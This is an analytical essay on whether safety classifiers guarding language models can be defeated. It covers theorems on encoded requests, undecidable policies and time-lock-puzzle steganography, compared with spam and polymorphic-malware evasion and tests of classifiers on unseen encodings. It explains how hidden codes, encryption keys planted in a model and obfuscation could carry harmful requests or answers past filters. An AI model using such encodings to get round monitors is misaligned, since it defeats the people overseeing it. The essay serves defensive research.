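Perfectly secure steganography defeats every classifier that sees only the text, but the sender and receiver need a shared key. Three research groups have proved other limits on the classifiers that guard language models. None of these limits is stated in terms of a training set, so whether they settle the dispute over training data depends on the theorems' assumptions.

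### Everything or nothing

In their 2023 paper, which a conference published in revised form as *Position* (2024), Glukhov and colleagues build a proof on their principle that a disallowed message stays disallowed after encoding if the receiver can decode it. They call this the invariance of semantic censorship. If P is the set of permitted strings and g is an invertible transformation, then

if x is not in P and the user knows g⁻¹, then g(x) is not in P.

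The impossibility theorems add two premises. First, the user may know any transformation, and the operator doesn't know which one. Second, the model can transform its own answer in any way the user describes. Together, these premises imply that P must be either empty or the set of all strings the model can produce.

Suppose a model can give only four answers. The operator permits "The ferns look dry" and "The kettle is on", and disallows "meet at noon" and "meet at five". A user tells the model to swap "meet at noon" with "The kettle is on", and "meet at five" with "The ferns look dry". When the model would have answered "meet at noon", it now writes "The kettle is on", and the user swaps it back. By the invariance principle, the operator must also disallow "The kettle is on" and, for the same reason, "The ferns look dry", which leaves no permitted answers. The only other consistent policy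 permits all four answers, because then there is no disallowed message to encode.

The general proof works the same way. If at least one string is permitted and at least one is disallowed, some invertible transformation swaps a permitted string with a disallowed one, and the user might know that transformation. The proof holds even when outputs have a maximum length, as they do in real models.

### What the operator doesn't know

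The transformation is hidden only from a classifier that reads just the answer. Glukhov and colleagues assume that the user gives the model instructions for it, so an exchange classifier, which also reads the request, can replace "The kettle is on" with the original sentence, just as the user does. They accept that their theorem doesn't cover such methods, but argue that these face other problems. An exchange classifier couldn't undo public-key encryption, but it could detect that the user had asked for it.

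The premise that models can apply the transformations was doubtful in 2023, because models often made arithmetic mistakes. Glukhov and colleagues expected it to hold mainly for models that could run code. It is more plausible now because several models follow short cipher rules almost perfectly. But the theorem allows *any* transformation, and most transformations have no description short enough for a user to type.

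Users also rarely know exactly which answers the operator permits. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker without that knowledge would have to choose a transformation blindly, such as a letter shift, and that the operator could block the result as unreadable.

The weakest step in the argument is the inference that a string must be blocked if it could be an encoding. Suppose 10,000 users receive the answer "The kettle is on", and ten of them know the swap that turns it into a disallowed message. Blocking the answer would stop ten disallowed messages and 9,990 harmless ones. Most operators would let it through and accept an error rate of 0.1%. The theorem's definition excludes this option, because a string is permitted only if no user could decode it into something disallowed. Any string could be decoded that way by users who had agreed on a code, so this standard would block every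 string.

A classifier that sees only the answer still has to treat all 10,000 users alike, however much training data it had, because the answer doesn't show who knows the swap. Restricting the model to a short list of approved answers doesn't remove the problem either. A choice between two approved answers carries one bit, so a long enough series of answers can in principle carry any message.

### Policies that no program can decide

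Amer and colleagues call a classifier a guard, and they call a guard exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. They treat a policy as a fixed set of forbidden strings and assume that the model can produce any finite string. They prove that an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some program, given any string, always finishes and correctly reports whether the policy forbids it.

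If such a program exists, the guard can simply run it. For the other direction, suppose we have an exact guard and want to know whether the policy forbids some string w:

1. Go through all prompts and all the random choices the model might make, in a fixed order, until the model produces w. The search must end, because the model can produce every string.
2. Give the guard that prompt together with w.
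3. The guard is exact, so its verdict is correct.

These steps are themselves a program that decides the policy. If no such program can exist, then neither can an exact guard.

A guard for an undecidable policy must also make infinitely many mistakes. If it made only finitely many, we could correct them with a list of exceptions, and the corrected guard would decide the policy, which is impossible.

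Whether a text contains a banned phrase is decidable, since a program can search for it, but whether a program will ever print "meet at noon" is undecidable. Any program can be rewritten to print nothing while it runs and then print "meet at noon" if it finishes. A filter that always answered this question correctly could therefore be used to determine whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case.

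Rice's theorem (1953) extends this to every policy about what programs compute, except those that forbid all programs or none. Glukhov and colleagues use it to argue that filtering a model's code is undecidable. Fred Cohen's proof that no algorithm can identify every computer virus is closely related. Amer and colleagues adapt Rice's theorem to the actions a program takes while running, since a program can do damage without finishing.

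They also consider a recipient who carries out any instructions exactly, with unlimited time and memory. No program can decide which messages would lead this recipient to do something harmful. Amer and colleagues note that the theorem doesn't apply to persuading people, who don't follow instructions this way.

A real receiver has to decode a message in a reasonable time, so a policy can forbid any text that a given decoder turns into a disallowed message within, say, ten million steps. That policy is decidable, because a program can run the decoder for that long and check the result. Time limits therefore remove the undecidability, although running every plausible decoder could take a lot of computation.

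### Infinitely many mistakes, perhaps very rare

Amer and colleagues stress that their theorem gives no lower bound on a guard's average error. A guard can make infinitely many mistakes and still have a low average error. If the first mistake has a probability of one in two million and each later mistake is half as likely as the one before, the probabilities add up to one in a million.

Undecidability doesn't force a high error rate, because for any policy there is some guard with as low an average error as we like. Some finite list of texts accounts for more than 99.9% of what the model writes. A guard that passes only the permitted texts on this list never passes a forbidden text, and it blocks a permitted one less than 0.1% of the time. Nobody could compile such a list for a real chatbot, whose longer answers almost never repeat, and no single algorithm could label every such list correctly.

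Average error says little about attackers, who choose their inputs. Let α be the share of uses that are attacks, σ the probability that an attack gets a forbidden output past the guard, and λ the smallest loss from each success. If no use has a negative loss, the expected loss per use is at least

α × σ × λ.

Suppose one use in 1,000 is an attack, one attack in five succeeds, and each success costs $50. The expected loss is then at least one cent per use, however accurate the guard is for everyone else. This bound applies to decidable policies too. Training might reduce σ, but the theorem doesn't address whether training can keep σ low against people who invent new encodings, which is where the coverage and open-endedness claims differ.

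Amer and colleagues recommend that policies defined by meaning or effect specify a tolerated error rate for a stated pattern of use and adversary. They also show that exact enforcement is sometimes possible elsewhere in a system. A monitor that watches a running program can stop it just before it deletes a file, even though no guard can always predict from the code whether the program would delete the file. Such monitoring doesn't help when the harm is in what a message says.

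Their results may seem to contradict Glukhov and colleagues' proof that filtering also fails for outputs of limited length. With a maximum length, there are only finitely many strings, so every policy is decidable and an exact guard exists, if only as an enormous table. If a policy is undecidable without a length limit, no general procedure can produce the right table for every length, but each table exists.

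Amer and colleagues explain that the two papers define a policy differently. In their own paper, a string is either forbidden or allowed, whoever receives it. In the four-answer example, an exact guard blocks "meet at noon" and "meet at five". For Glukhov and colleagues, whether "The kettle is on" is forbidden depends on what its recipient can decode. No single table of strings can enforce that rule, because the same string is allowed for one user and forbidden for another. If the operator knew which transformation each user had, it could make a separate table for each user.

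### Time-lock puzzles

An exact guard may exist but take too long to run. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem using time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve.

Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed a design in 1996. The maker multiplies two large primes, p and q, to get n, and picks a random number r. The solution is

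r^(2^t) mod n,

where "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. A solver who doesn't know p and q has to start with r and square it t times, taking the remainder each time. The maker can use a shortcut, which is to replace the exponent 2^t by its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1).

For example, let p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, so n = 77. The solver's ten squarings give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. The maker divides 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by 60, which leaves a remainder of 4, and gets the same answer from 2⁴ = 16.

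If the primes are hundreds of digits long and the puzzle takes a billion squarings, the maker needs only a few thousand multiplications. A solver who can do a million squarings per second needs about 17 minutes. Extra computers don't help, because each squaring starts from the result of the one before.

### Filters with less time than the model

To hide "meet at noon" in a prompt, the sender encrypts the message using the solution to a puzzle as the key. The sender then makes the puzzle and the encrypted message look like random bits, and uses those bits to choose the words of an innocent-looking prompt. A suitable model recovers the bits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the message and acts on it.

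Ball and colleagues prove that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model to which users can send harmful requests disguised as those prompts, and no input classifier much faster than the model can tell the disguised prompts from the innocent ones. The user and the model don't need to share a key. The theorem covers every classifier within the time limit, whatever data it was trained on. Ball and colleagues therefore write in the 2026 conference version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, that such barriers "cannot be overcome through better training data".

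A classifier that runs as long as the model can overcome this barrier, though, because it can solve the puzzle too. This is consistent with the parity argument, which assumes the classifier has at least as much computing power as the model. The model in the proof also answers the hidden request in plain text, so an output classifier could still catch the answer.

The formal theorem covers only classifiers that are much faster than the model. They must take fewer than about t^ε steps, for some unspecified ε below 1. If ε were 1/2, a puzzle of a trillion squarings would defeat classifiers limited to fewer than about a million steps, but the theorem wouldn't apply to a classifier with a tenth of the model's time. That classifier would probably fail too if there is no way to speed up the squaring, though that is a stronger assumption than the proof uses.

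Ball and colleagues defend the assumption that the classifier is weaker by noting that Llama Guard 4 has about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models it might protect. But a language model does most of its arithmetic in parallel, while a time-lock puzzle has to be solved one step at a time, so a model with a hundred times as many parameters gains little on such a puzzle. A large gap in the ability to solve it would come from letting the model run much longer than the classifier, for example by giving the model a tool that runs code.

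Two more theorems in the 2025 version cover stronger classifiers. In one, the user and the model share a secret key. No classifier that runs in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the key's length) can detect the hidden prompts, even if the classifier has more computing power than the model. In the other, the user encrypts the message with the model's public key, which the classifier also knows. An ordinary hosted model has no secret or private key unless someone trains one into it, so these theorems matter mostly to an operator who doesn't trust the model's source.

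Ball and colleagues also extend the argument to filters that rewrite prompts. Hidden prompts survive if the filter makes only edits that a robust watermark (a hidden statistical mark in generated text) can withstand.

### Outputs that nobody can judge in time

For output classifiers, Ball and colleagues construct a model whose answers contain locked messages, and a measure of harm that depends on the messages' content. No efficient classifier can tell these answers from ordinary ones, even if it has more computing power than the model and is given the prompt.

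In the strongest version, unlocking a message takes exponentially many steps, so no human receiver could do it either. Ball and colleagues interpret the measure of harm as the world's eventual response to an answer. Their example is a complicated business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients, and whose harm may be hard to foresee. This is a limit on predicting consequences and has little to do with people who disguise messages they want someone to read.

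The result comes closer to describing encodings if the puzzle is quicker to solve. A user who can spend a day on an answer has 86,400 times as long as a classifier that can spend only a second. This user needs only time to solve the puzzle, and doesn't have to know an inverse transformation as Glukhov and colleagues' user does. The model still has to hide the puzzle in its answer.

### Are the models too contrived?

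The obvious objection is that nobody would build these models. The model in the main theorem searches every prompt for a hidden puzzle, and in the formal proof it has a list of the short messages it should obey. Ball and colleagues concede that its behaviour may be contrived.

Ball and colleagues reply that cryptographers have often seen artificial-looking weaknesses turn into real attacks. In 2016, a thief took more than $60 million from programs on Ethereum, a blockchain that runs financial contracts as code. The attack relied on re-entrancy, in which an outside program calls a contract again before the first call has finished. Ball and colleagues say people had considered re-entrancy a theoretical edge case.

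The example is a good reason not to dismiss a weakness just because it looks artificial, but we can't infer from it how many such weaknesses never lead to an attack. Also, the Ethereum flaw was already present in working programs, while the hidden puzzle-solving first has to get into a model.

An ordinary model might solve a puzzle if the user asked it to, but the request would be visible in the prompt. The classifier might be unable to read the hidden message, but it could detect that there was one and block it. The prompt would no longer look entirely innocent, and producing one that does is the theorem's main achievement.

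Ball and colleagues also report experiments in which existing classifiers missed encoded requests. But a computer could undo those encodings almost instantly. The classifiers failed because they lacked the skill to decode them, which training might provide, not because they lacked the time, as in the theorem.

A better reply is that the theorem's importance depends on who is using the classifier. An outside auditor may want a guarantee that works for any model, including one whose weights it can't inspect. A single model that defeats every fast classifier rules out that guarantee, however strange the model is. A developer that trained its own model and wants to protect it from users needs a much weaker guarantee, which the theorem doesn't rule out.

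### If the cryptography fails

Nearly all of Ball and colleagues' results depend on cryptographic assumptions, unlike those of Glukhov and colleagues and Amer and colleagues. One assumption is that repeated squaring has no shortcut, which decades of experience support but nobody has proved. Anyone who could factor n would have the puzzle maker's shortcut, and a large enough quantum computer could factor it. Cryptographers have designed other puzzles based on mathematics that may resist quantum computers, but the 2025 version of Ball and colleagues' paper leaves open whether the main theorem can use them.

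In December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms, so the weaknesses may or may not affect the squaring puzzle. The weaknesses do not affect the new post-quantum standards, so they give no reason to doubt the theorems that need only some secure form of encryption.

| Result | Main assumptions | Conclusion | Bearing on the coverage claim |
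|---|---|---|---|
| Glukhov and colleagues | The user may know any transformation, the model can apply it, and the classifier sees only the answer | The operator must permit every output or none | Data can't replace missing information about the user, but a classifier that reads the whole conversation may have it |
| Amer and colleagues | The model can produce any string, and the policy is a fixed set | An exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable | Rules out perfect coverage of undecidable policies, but not a very low error rate |
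| Ball and colleagues, input classifiers | Squaring puzzles are secure, the classifier is much faster than the model, and the model looks for hidden puzzles | The classifier can't detect the hidden prompts | Data doesn't help for such a model, but more computing time does |
| Ball and colleagues, shared or public key | Secure encryption exists, and the model holds a secret key | No polynomial-time classifier can detect the hidden prompts | Neither data nor a larger classifier helps if someone has put a key in the model |
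| Ball and colleagues, output classifiers | Squaring puzzles are secure, and harm depends on a locked message in the answer | No efficient classifier can detect the harmful answers | Data doesn't help, but the result matters for encodings only if a receiver has time to unlock the message |

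## What happened to spam and malware filters

The impossibility theorems limit what any classifier can do, but they don't establish how often real attackers reach those limits. Spam filters and antivirus programs have faced adaptive attackers for decades, so their history is some of the best evidence available. The two cases have different receivers, since spam has to make sense to a stranger who wasn't expecting it, while malware (harmful software) has to run on a processor.

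### Misspellings and innocent words

Early spam filters classified messages mainly by their words. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes how spammers misspelled words and added innocent ones, then switched to new tricks once filters could detect these.

Spammers can write a single word in trillions of ways using only two techniques, substituting look-alike characters and inserting punctuation. Suppose readers can recognise each of the seven letters in "aspirin" in ten forms, and each of the six gaps between letters can be empty or hold one of nine punctuation marks. There are then 10⁷ × 10⁶, or ten trillion, ways to write the word. A filter that converts look-alike characters to plain letters and deletes the punctuation turns all of them into "aspirin".

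Countering obfuscation can cause false positives. A filter that searches for "aspirin" inside longer words will flag "aspiring". If spammers start putting spaces or periods between the letters, the filter has to ignore those too, and then it will find "aspirin" in "I gasp. I ring the bell."

Added words are harder to deal with because the filter has nothing to undo. Many filters of the time used a method called naive Bayes, which gives each word w a weight based on how often it occurs in spam and in legitimate mail, and adds up the weights:

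score = Σ log₂(P(w | spam) / P(w | legitimate)).

If "cheap" occurs in 8% of spam and 1% of legitimate mail, its weight is log₂ 8 = 3. If "aspirin" has a weight of 2, an advertisement for cheap aspirin scores 5. Suppose the recipient is a linguist, whose legitimate mail contains "linguistics" 16 times as often as spam does, and "syntax" four times as often. Those words have weights of −4 and −2. Adding both words to the advertisement lowers its score to −1, so a filter that blocks only positive scores lets it through.

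### A filter that expects to be fooled

Dalvi and colleagues model spam filtering as a game between the spammer and the filter. Every change to a message costs the spammer something, and every spam message delivered earns a fixed amount. The spammer makes the cheapest set of changes that gets the message through, or makes none if they would cost more than the delivery earns.

A filter can look for signs that a spammer has added words to disguise a message. A spammer who wants to do as little work as possible stops adding words as soon as the message passes. The disguised message scores just below the spam limit, and removing any one of the added words would push it back over. For each incoming message, the filter adds up the probabilities of all the original spam messages that such a spammer would have turned into it.

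Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages sent to a linguistics mailing list. In one set of tests, an ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 of the spam messages. When the simulated spammer could add up to 20 words, the ordinary filter missed all 481, while the new filter missed 93. Replacing words with synonyms got 408 messages past the ordinary filter and 164 past the new one.

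The new filter depends heavily on the assumption that spammers disguise their messages, so it treats an obvious, undisguised advertisement as probably legitimate. By the paper's formula, spam with no added words would get through whenever adding them would have been worthwhile for the spammer. An operator could run the ordinary filter as well, but that would bring back the false positives that the new one avoids.

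Dalvi and colleagues also simulated many rounds of the spammer adapting and the filter retraining. Neither side reached a stable strategy, and the filter's performance alternated between two levels. When spammers added a set of innocent words to their messages, the retrained filter associated those words with spam, so spammers stopped using them. By the next round, the filter treated the words as innocent again, and spammers went back to them.

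Attackers here never run out of disguises, even though they invent no new ones. Each new model learns only from the latest round, so attackers can reuse older disguises. A filter that also trained on its older data might stop this cycle.

The simulated spammer knows exactly how the filter works. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, call that assumption unrealistic and study what a spammer can find out by probing the filter. They give efficient methods for learning enough to get past filters that add up weights, as naive Bayes does. A spammer who can send test messages therefore doesn't need inside knowledge to find useful words.

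### Distorted pictures

Spammers also put their text into images, where a text-only filter cannot detect it. The filter's operator then needs software that recognises letters in images, and spammers can distort the letters as long as people can still read them.

The best count of such distortions comes from *Stealthy Porn* (Yuan, Tang and colleagues, 2019), which searched about four million images from Baidu Tieba, a Chinese forum, and Sina Weibo, a microblogging site, for pornography advertisements that had evaded automatic detectors. Advertisers had to include contact details and leave enough of the picture clear to attract customers, so the software picked out images containing text or a QR code, then examined each person in the picture separately.

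It found 4,353 evasive images, which Yuan and colleagues sorted into seven main types of distortion:

| Distortion | Images |
|---|---|
| Added noise | 2,130 |
| Covering part of the picture | 1,517 |
| Rotation | 1,083 |
| Blurring | 829 |
| Changed colours | 160 |
| Added texture | 132 |
| Transparency or overlay | 46 |

Advertisers often combined these, and 816 images had at least three. Four widely used detectors all missed the same 35.6% of the collection, and the best detector caught 1,728 images. These figures make the detectors look worse than they are, because the collection included only images that at least one detector had missed. The list of seven could also be incomplete, since a distortion that defeated the search software would not appear in it.

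Some of the gaps look easy to close. When Yuan and colleagues altered ordinary pornographic images themselves, rotating the images by 90 or 180 degrees made little difference to two of the detectors, but rotating them by 45 degrees made them much harder to detect. They suggest that the training data lacked images at such angles. Developers can generate those automatically, so this supports the coverage claim. *Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations* offers a standard test that simulates the obfuscations people use against platforms' filters.

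Yuan and colleagues also looked for advertisements with changes too small for people to notice, which an attacker calculates from the detector's inner workings, and found none. To check that their software could detect such images, they made 200, and it caught 196. The advertisers seem to have relied on a fixed set of ordinary editing effects. In the largest campaign, 1,238 of the 1,325 images were versions of a single picture.

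ZBar, a common open-source scanner, could not read 595 of 1,430 QR codes in the collection that worked in WeChat, the app customers would use. A platform that checks codes with a weaker scanner than its users have will miss links that those users can open.

### Banned tags on Instagram

Instagram banned searches for several tags used by communities that promote eating disorders, and put warnings on others. *#thyghgapp* (2016), by Stevie Chancellor and colleagues, examined 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014 and found that members respelled tags to get around the restrictions. A follow-up by Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues, *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* (2017), found that respelling became more frequent over time.

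A few techniques account for many altered spellings. *#thighgap to #thyghgapp* (Stewart and Eisenstein, 2017) lists three: spelling by sound ("jus" for "just"), replacing letters with similar-looking characters, and using one character for a whole syllable ("b4" for "before").

According to Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (2016), posts under the respelled tags discussed self-harm, isolation and suicidal thoughts more often than posts in the wider community. This doesn't prove the ban made anyone worse, because the most distressed members may have been the most likely to follow the new tags. The researchers suggested letting people search for the original tags but showing them links to organisations that can help.

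A ban on exact tags is about the weakest filter possible. It does not learn from examples, so its failure is evidence against listing strings rather than against training classifiers. Tags are also harder to hide than private messages, because a respelled tag is useful only if other members can find it, and then moderators can find it too.

### Who sends the message, and how often

Respelling a word doesn't change which computer sent the message or how many copies went out. If one recipient in 100,000 buys something, a spammer needs to send millions of messages to make a living, and that volume is hard to hide. Since February 2024, Google has imposed two requirements that don't depend on message content on anyone sending more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses. These senders must prove which domain their mail comes from and keep the share that users report as spam below 0.3%.

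Yuan and colleagues found similar patterns behind the evasive images. One picture was posted 4,171 times by 251 accounts. By the end of August 2018, Baidu had banned or deleted 2,748 of the 3,080 Tieba accounts involved, although its image detector recognised only 1,546 of the 4,353 images. On Weibo, 399 of 472 accounts were still active. Account records have a weakness too, because the advertisers had hijacked some of the accounts from ordinary users.

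It is hard to say how much of the later success of spam filters came from these signals, because providers usually publish results for the whole filter and don't separate the effect of reading the message from that of checking the sender. A low rate of spam in people's inboxes is therefore only weak evidence that text classifiers have learned to handle obfuscation.

### Code that decrypts itself

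The simplest way to detect a virus is to search files for a signature, a sequence of bytes copied from a known specimen. Virus writers responded by encrypting the body of the virus with a different key in each copy. A processor can't run encrypted code, so each copy also needs a decryptor, a short unencrypted routine that restores the body. In early encrypted viruses the decryptor was the same in every copy, so antivirus companies used it as the signature.

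Oligomorphic viruses select their decryptors from a set that might contain a few hundred, which is still few enough for analysts to list.

Polymorphic viruses generate a new decryptor for each copy. They insert instructions that do nothing, change the order of steps, or replace one instruction with another that has the same effect. In *On the Infeasibility of Modeling Polymorphic Shellcode*, Song, Locasto and colleagues (2007) mention a tool whose author had documented 55 harmless one-byte instructions to use as filler. These give 55¹⁰, or about 2.5 × 10¹⁷, possible sequences of ten instructions. As with the spellings of "aspirin", a scanner doesn't need to list the sequences if it can recognise the 55 instructions and skip them.

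Metamorphic code rewrites the entire program, so copies differ even when nothing is encrypted. It is difficult to write because each version has to do the same job as the last.

### Two proofs about viruses

Fred Cohen's proof from the 1980s that no program can identify every virus without error goes as follows:

1. Suppose there is a program D that takes any program, always finishes, and correctly reports whether it is a virus, meaning that it copies itself into other programs.
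2. Write a program P that contains D and runs it on P itself.
3. If D reports that P is a virus, P stops without copying itself. If D reports that P isn't a virus, P copies itself into another program.
4. D's report is wrong in both cases, so there can be no such D.

The proof shows that each detector misclassifies at least one program, P, but not how many ordinary viruses a detector has to miss. An antivirus company could deal with P by flagging every program that contains a copy of its detector, which would inconvenience almost nobody. The proof also doesn't apply to a detector that is allowed to leave some programs unclassified.

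Mutating viruses can be hard to identify even when their length is limited. In 2003, Diomidis Spinellis proved that reliably identifying mutating viruses of bounded length is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but nobody knows a method that finds solutions quickly in every case.

Spinellis used the satisfiability problem, which is to determine whether some combination of true and false values makes a logical formula true. For "A or B, but not both", setting A to true and B to false works. With 100 variables, there are about 10³⁰ combinations. Spinellis described a virus that tests these combinations as it reproduces. Whether a suspicious program could be its descendant then depends on whether the formula has a solution. Anyone with a fast and perfectly reliable detector for this virus could therefore solve satisfiability problems quickly.

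This result concerns the worst case, and virus writers have no obvious reason to put difficult logic problems in their code. Attackers also face hard problems. Finding the spammer's best set of changes in the spam game is NP-hard, but Dalvi and colleagues' approximate method worked well enough for the spammer and took less than five milliseconds per message in two of their three versions of the game, and about half a second in the third. An approximate answer can be enough for a virus scanner too.

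### Two million decoding routines

Song and colleagues asked the more practical question of whether anyone with unlimited samples of polymorphic code could build a model of it. They studied shellcode, code that an attacker injects into a running program, often over a network. Its decryptor, usually 30 to 50 bytes long, is the hardest part to disguise because it has to be able to run.

They first collected 10,000 decryptors from each of six tools that produce polymorphic shellcode. The tools' variety ranged from 0.07 to 0.91, on a scale where random bytes score 1. Some tools left obvious traces, and one put the same nine bytes in every decryptor, which is enough for a signature. But the traces differed between tools, so a signature for one didn't detect the others' output.

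Song and colleagues next searched for short decoding routines that no tool had produced. There are about 1.2 × 10²⁴ (2⁸⁰) ten-byte strings, too many to test one by one, so they used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines the most successful candidates. They started it with about 45,000 strings from existing tools, ran each new string in a controlled environment, and kept those that changed nearby memory as decryptors do. After several weeks, the search had found about two million distinct strings and showed no sign of slowing.

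The strings also had no visible pattern in common. Song and colleagues plotted every three-byte sequence in the strings, and the points filled the whole space of possible sequences. They concluded that neither signatures nor statistics of this kind could represent the class.

Both findings are weaker than they look. The search accepted any string that repeatedly modified nearby memory, even if it couldn't decode anything, whereas a real decryptor has to restore one particular program. Many of the two million strings may also be near copies, because the search sometimes made new strings by adding one to the last byte of a string it had already found. Two million ten-byte strings contain at most 16 million three-byte sequences, slightly fewer than the 16.8 million that exist, so "saturated" can only mean that the plot had no obvious gaps.

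More fundamentally, byte patterns are a poor way to decide whether a class is learnable. A collection of texts encoded with random substitution tables would also have nearly uniform letter frequencies overall, yet ALICE learned to decode such texts. Song and colleagues have good evidence that surface patterns don't identify decryptors, but that doesn't affect a detector that checks what the code does.

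They proposed modelling normal content instead of attacks. Anyone who models attacks has to keep up with what attackers invent, they argue, whereas the traffic to any one site is fairly regular. The operator can learn what is normal there and send everything else to a closely monitored copy of the server, which processes the request and reveals whether it was an attack. A false alarm then only delays a legitimate request.

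Attackers can respond by making their code resemble normal traffic. Song and colleagues built a tool that did this by adding filler bytes, and suggested that operators keep their model of normal traffic secret or vary it at random. In a longer paper with the same title, Song, Locasto and colleagues (2009) write a little more cautiously that a model of normal content "might be a more reliable solution".

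### Running the code to see what it does

An antivirus program can run a suspicious file in isolation in an emulator, a program that imitates a processor, until the file has decrypted itself, and then search the result for an ordinary signature. This works against polymorphic malware, because every version of the decryptor restores the same body, but not against metamorphic code, which has no constant body to find.

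*Network-level polymorphic shellcode detection using emulation* (Polychronakis, Anagnostakis and Markatos, 2006) applied emulation to network traffic. Earlier systems tried to recognise shellcode by examining its instructions without running them. This fails if the code rewrites its own instructions as it runs, because the ones that matter aren't there at the start.

Their detector treats each incoming request as if it were a program and tries to run it from many starting points. It raises an alarm if the code first finds out where it is in memory and then reads from at least 19 places within the request. A decryptor needs to know its own location to find the encrypted part, which it then reads and decrypts piece by piece.

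The number 19 came from tests on both random inputs and decryptors. In two million random inputs, no stretch of accidental code that met the first condition made more than six such reads, while the simplest decryptors made 32 for a short piece of shellcode. The emulator correctly decrypted all 1,000 samples from each of ten tools. The detector also caught every attack the team launched against a test machine.

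None of this required a training set of decryptors. The rule describes something that self-decrypting code has to do, so it also applies to decryptors that haven't been written yet.

Polychronakis and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their detector. To keep up with traffic, its emulator stops running a piece of code after a set number of instructions, such as 2,048, so a decryptor can evade it by running enough useless instructions first. Time-lock puzzles exploit the same gap in computing time between a filter and the system it protects. The emulator also has no access to the target computer's memory, so it can't correctly run code that depends on what is stored there. The detector misses shellcode that doesn't decrypt itself, and because it runs on the network, it can't inspect requests sent over encrypted connections.

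They also doubted that such detectors force attackers to use more resources. Getting around the detectors, including their own, had been "relatively straightforward" and seemed to require nothing extra from the attacker, while the defender needed a lot of computing.

### What attackers really used

Three years later, the first author's *Generic Detection of Code Injection Attacks using Network-level Emulation* (Polychronakis, 2009) reported the results of running the detector on four research and educational networks, on two of them from March 2007 to October 2008. It caught more than 1.2 million attacks on real computers and raised no false alarms.

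After decryption, these attacks contained 98,602 different pieces of code. But when Polychronakis compared the decryptors, ignoring differences in keys and memory addresses, he found only 41 distinct ones. Most were variations on simple, widely used routines, and none seemed to come from the advanced polymorphic tools that anyone could download.

Polychronakis counted 41 decoding routines, far fewer than the figure of two million would lead us to expect, because the count covered only routines that attackers used, while Song and colleagues measured what attackers could produce. Even if each of the 41 had appeared only once, the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next attack would use a new routine would be 41 in 1.2 million, or about 0.003%.

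That estimate covers only attacks the detector could catch, and only attackers who don't change their methods. The attackers in the sample had little reason to try harder. Polychronakis suspected that the keys differed because tools were avoiding bytes that would have broken the attack, not because attackers were trying to hide. He expected advanced tools to become common eventually, as had already happened with the programs criminals use to disguise malware files.

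By 2009, Polychronakis had added rules to the detector for shellcode that relies on the target's memory and for several kinds that don't decrypt themselves, covering some of the gaps described in 2006. But someone had to study how each kind of code worked to write its rule, so a detector that runs code still needs updates, though far fewer than a list of signatures.

### From processors to language models

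The closest parallel to a malware decryptor is a user's explanation of a code to a language model. Malware has to carry its decryptor unencrypted, and the model likewise has to be able to understand the user's explanation. A classifier that follows the explanation and decodes the message before judging it does roughly what an emulator does. The success of emulation is a good reason to expect that this approach can work on codes that aren't in any training set.

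Content classifiers also have limits similar to those of emulation. A classifier with limited compute can run out of time, and one that receives only part of the conversation is like an emulator that can't access the target's memory.

Imitating a language model is much harder than imitating a processor, though. An emulator can reproduce a processor's results exactly, with little compute, because the processor's manual defines what every instruction does. There is no such specification of how a language model will interpret an invented code, so a classifier may need to be about as capable as the model it protects.

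Deciding what to flag is also harder with language models. Requests to a web server rarely decrypt themselves, so Polychronakis and colleagues could treat decryption as a sign of attack without examining the decrypted content. Language models often decode text for harmless reasons, so a classifier has to judge the decoded message too.

Spam filters have advantages that language-model developers often lack. A spammer's disguised message has to make sense to millions of strangers, which is probably why so few techniques appear in spam. Someone asking a language model a question may need only one answer, and can give the model instructions for reading a code that no stranger would work out. Sender reputation and message volume are also less useful for judging a person who sends a single message, although an account that makes many failed attempts still leaves a record.

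Modelling normal content transfers least well to general-purpose chatbots. A single website's traffic may be regular enough for unusual requests to stand out, but a chatbot's ordinary users send it poetry, genetic sequences and half-finished programs in dozens of languages. The approach is more likely to work in a narrow service, such as an assistant that only books train tickets, where a message full of unexplained symbols would be rare and the operator could ask the customer to rephrase it.

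## Tests of language-model classifiers on unfamiliar encodings

Several teams have tested language-model classifiers on encodings that were not in the classifiers' training data, and most report high scores. But a classifier can score well without being able to handle new encodings, and some of the tests do not rule this out.

### What a fair test needs

If a developer trains a classifier on messages whose letters are shifted by 1 to 20 places and tests it on shifts of 21 to 25, a good result shows only that the classifier can handle new keys for a cipher it was trained on. ALICE can handle new substitution tables, for example, but it can't decode other ciphers. To test for new kinds of encoding, the developer has to keep a whole family of encodings, and any close relatives, out of the training data.

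The target model must also be able to decode the test messages. If it understands only 100 of 1,000 encoded requests, at least 900 would fail even without a classifier. Testers who counted those failures as blocked attacks would wrongly conclude that the system stops at least 90% of attacks. They can avoid this error by first removing every request that fails on a model without safeguards.

The test also needs harmless messages in the same encodings. A classifier that flags all encoded text will catch every harmful message without decoding any of them, but it will also block "phhw dw qrrq" ("meet at noon" with each letter shifted forward by three). If half the messages in each encoding are harmless, that classifier gets only 50% right.

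Finally, attackers in these tests should be free to adapt, because a fixed set of messages can't include what they would try next after seeing those messages blocked.

### Anthropic's held-out attacks

Sharma and colleagues varied the synthetic training data for their constitutional classifiers by applying transformations singly and in combination, so one example could be both paraphrased and translated. They also had a language model write new attacks from descriptions of known attack techniques. They trained the input classifier to block requests that try to set up a code for the model's answer, so it can stop some codes without decoding anything.

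Their test on held-out attempts meets the condition about decoding, because the team removed attempts that failed on a model without safety training. The set included other new attack strategies as well as new transformations, so the refusal rate of over 95% is not specific to encodings.

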